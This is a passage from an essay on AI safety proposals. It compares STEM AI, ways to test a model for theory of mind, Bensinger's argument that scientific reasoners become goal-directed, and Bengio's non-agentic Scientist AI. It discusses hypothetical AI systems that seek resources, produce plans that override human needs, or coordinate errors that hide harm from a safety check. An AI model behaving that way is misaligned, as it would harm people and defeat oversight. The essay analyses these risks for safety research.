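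Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training in a virtual world that a program generates, which should leak less information about people than human text or video. Some may still leak, because people choose the world's rules and the tasks that earn a reward.

### How to test for a model of minds

The choice of training data can't guarantee that a system is ignorant of minds, so developers would have to test for that ignorance. A high score on false-belief stories would be poor evidence that the system models minds, and a STEM AI might fail them only because it lacked everyday knowledge, such as what a basket is.

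Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, propose a stricter standard. They ask whether a system has a coherent, abstract and consistent model of how mental states cause behaviour, even if that model differs from the human one. Consistency means the model works in both directions. If a system predicts that a hungry person who thinks there is food in the left box will open that box, it should also be able to infer the belief from the action.

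GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, matched human judgements on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of what people would do were often inconsistent with its inferences about what they were thinking. The result is weak evidence about current models, but testing for this kind of consistency suits a STEM AI well because it doesn't assume that the system thinks about minds as people do.

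Testers could show such a system shapes moving around a grid. One shape might head for a target that moved while a wall blocked the shape's view. Sahin and colleagues' results on computer code suggest that a system could pass some of these tests by only tracking out-of-date records. Testers would therefore need cases where the shape's goal and its information both vary, and only the combination predicts its next move.

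Developers could also examine a system's internal mechanisms for signs that it models minds. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) looks for mechanisms that language models use both for theory of mind and for working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. A mechanism used in several social tasks is better evidence of a real model of minds than success on any one of them.

Another test is how easily the model can be retrained to predict agents. O'Brien and colleagues note that several researchers treat resistance to retraining as strong evidence that a model lacks the machinery for an ability. Suppose a STEM AI learns to predict agents from 1,000 examples, while a network of the same size trained only on sequences of brackets needs a million. The STEM AI probably already had most of the necessary machinery. It would be more reassuring if the STEM AI learned slowly. But a system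 that reasons well enough to do science should learn most things quickly, so the systems people most want to build are the least likely to pass this test.

Passing would not make a system harmless in any case. GPT-4o could hold a persuasive conversation without meeting Muchovej and colleagues' standard.

### What a STEM AI could not do

Hubinger's main objection to STEM AI is that it could not help align other AI systems. STEM AI's safety depends on not thinking about people, and alignment means getting an AI to do what people want. None of the other ten proposals has this drawback.

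The objection may be slightly too strong. Finding better ways to analyse a neural network, or proving that a program has a certain property, is mostly mathematics. But the networks that most need analysis learned from human text, so a STEM AI that analysed one would be studying a detailed model of people.

Its other discoveries might include better chips or learning algorithms, which would make advanced AI easier to build but no safer. Hubinger compares this to a "vulnerable world", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a level of technology at which civilisation is likely to be devastated unless it governs itself very differently.

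Hubinger suggests using the STEM AI to develop technologies that might help with alignment, such as running a copy of a human brain on a computer, but is unsure this would work. That example also fits poorly with a system that must not learn about people. Garrabrant accepts that the approach postpones part of the problem, because human values have to shape the future at some point.

Misuse is a more immediate concern. Maiwald and colleagues studied viral proteins because protein models might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. A STEM AI would be just as useful for that, and it would be worse than a general-purpose model at guessing why someone wanted the design. People would have to decide who could use it and for what.

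### Bensinger's argument that general science is dangerous in itself

Rob Bensinger of MIRI doubts that leaving data about people out of training would remove the main danger. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* concerns "STEM-level" systems, which have the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as people do. Bensinger expects such systems to pursue goals by default, whatever subject they work on.

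New science is hard, the argument goes, because a researcher could pursue endless facts and questions, and almost all of them lead nowhere. To make progress, a system has to direct its thinking towards the few that matter. Bensinger argues that if a system is strategic about its own thinking, developers will find it much harder to stop it from being strategic about the outside world. Human evolution is one precedent. Natural selection never rewarded skill at astrophysics, but it produced general reasoners with goals, who later turned out to be good at it.

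Goals then lead to the conflict that Hubinger describes under outer alignment, since more resources and fewer obstacles help with almost any aim. Bensinger adds that the danger lies partly in the plans themselves. If people asked for a plan to cool the planet within five years, many of the plans that would work would also do great damage, because a plan forceful enough to overcome every difficulty tends to override other things too. The system that produced the plan need not want anything or know that people exist. Not knowing about people might make the damage worse, because the plan would take no account of what they need.

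AlphaProof is a small test of the step from inner to outer strategy, since it plans its proofs carefully but only within Lean. It is only slight evidence against Bensinger, because it can't act outside Lean and is nowhere near a general scientist. It does suggest that a limited environment can confine strategic thinking at AlphaProof's level.

The argument is strongest for a system that carries out its own plans in the world. If the system knows nothing about people, and people read each plan first, they can do the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant want, though a plan may still be too complicated for them to judge. Bensinger makes a similar point about people who carry out steps they don't understand.

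### Scientist AI keeps the people and gives up the goals

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who leads LawZero's research, takes nearly the opposite approach to STEM AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a system that explains human behaviour, including deception, without imitating it or pursuing goals. They argue that such a system can model an agent without being an agent itself.

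In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a possible method in which software rewrites the data before training to separate what someone said from what is true. If a company announces that its drug is safe, the software records that the company made this claim on a certain date. "The drug is safe" remains a separate statement, and the system has to estimate its probability.

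A model of minds helps a scientific reasoner judge how far to trust a source. Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of being safe. Its maker wants to sell it, so it would announce that the drug is safe 99% of the time if it is and 90% of the time if it isn't. The announcement should raise the probability of safety only to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90), or about 52%. If an independent laboratory reports 90% of safe drugs and 10% of unsafe ones as safe, its report that the drug is safe would raise the probability to 90%. A system without a model of motives would have to estimate each source's reliability from its track record, and many sources have none. STEM AI would therefore be at a disadvantage wherever science depends on other people's reports.

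Bengio and colleagues rely on the training process for safety. Training rewards the predictor for explaining a fixed set of data, and never for what happens after someone uses a prediction, so training does not directly favour predictions that steer people. A separate program withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would cause too much harm.

A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The 2026 paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce one. A key assumption is that such coordinated errors are rare among the predictors that training might reach. If 20 errors were all necessary and each had an independent one-in-ten chance, the probability of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. But neural networks reuse internal features for many questions, so a single bad feature could cause all 20 errors.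 The paper includes an attempt to bound this effect. It also specifies what the rewriting software must achieve but does not supply a finished version, so the hardest practical step remains open.

The proof covers hidden aims in the predictor but not unintentional errors or misuse. The 2025 paper acknowledges that someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to achieve a goal and telling it what happened. That agent would understand people very well from the start, while a STEM AI used the same way would have to acquire that understanding.
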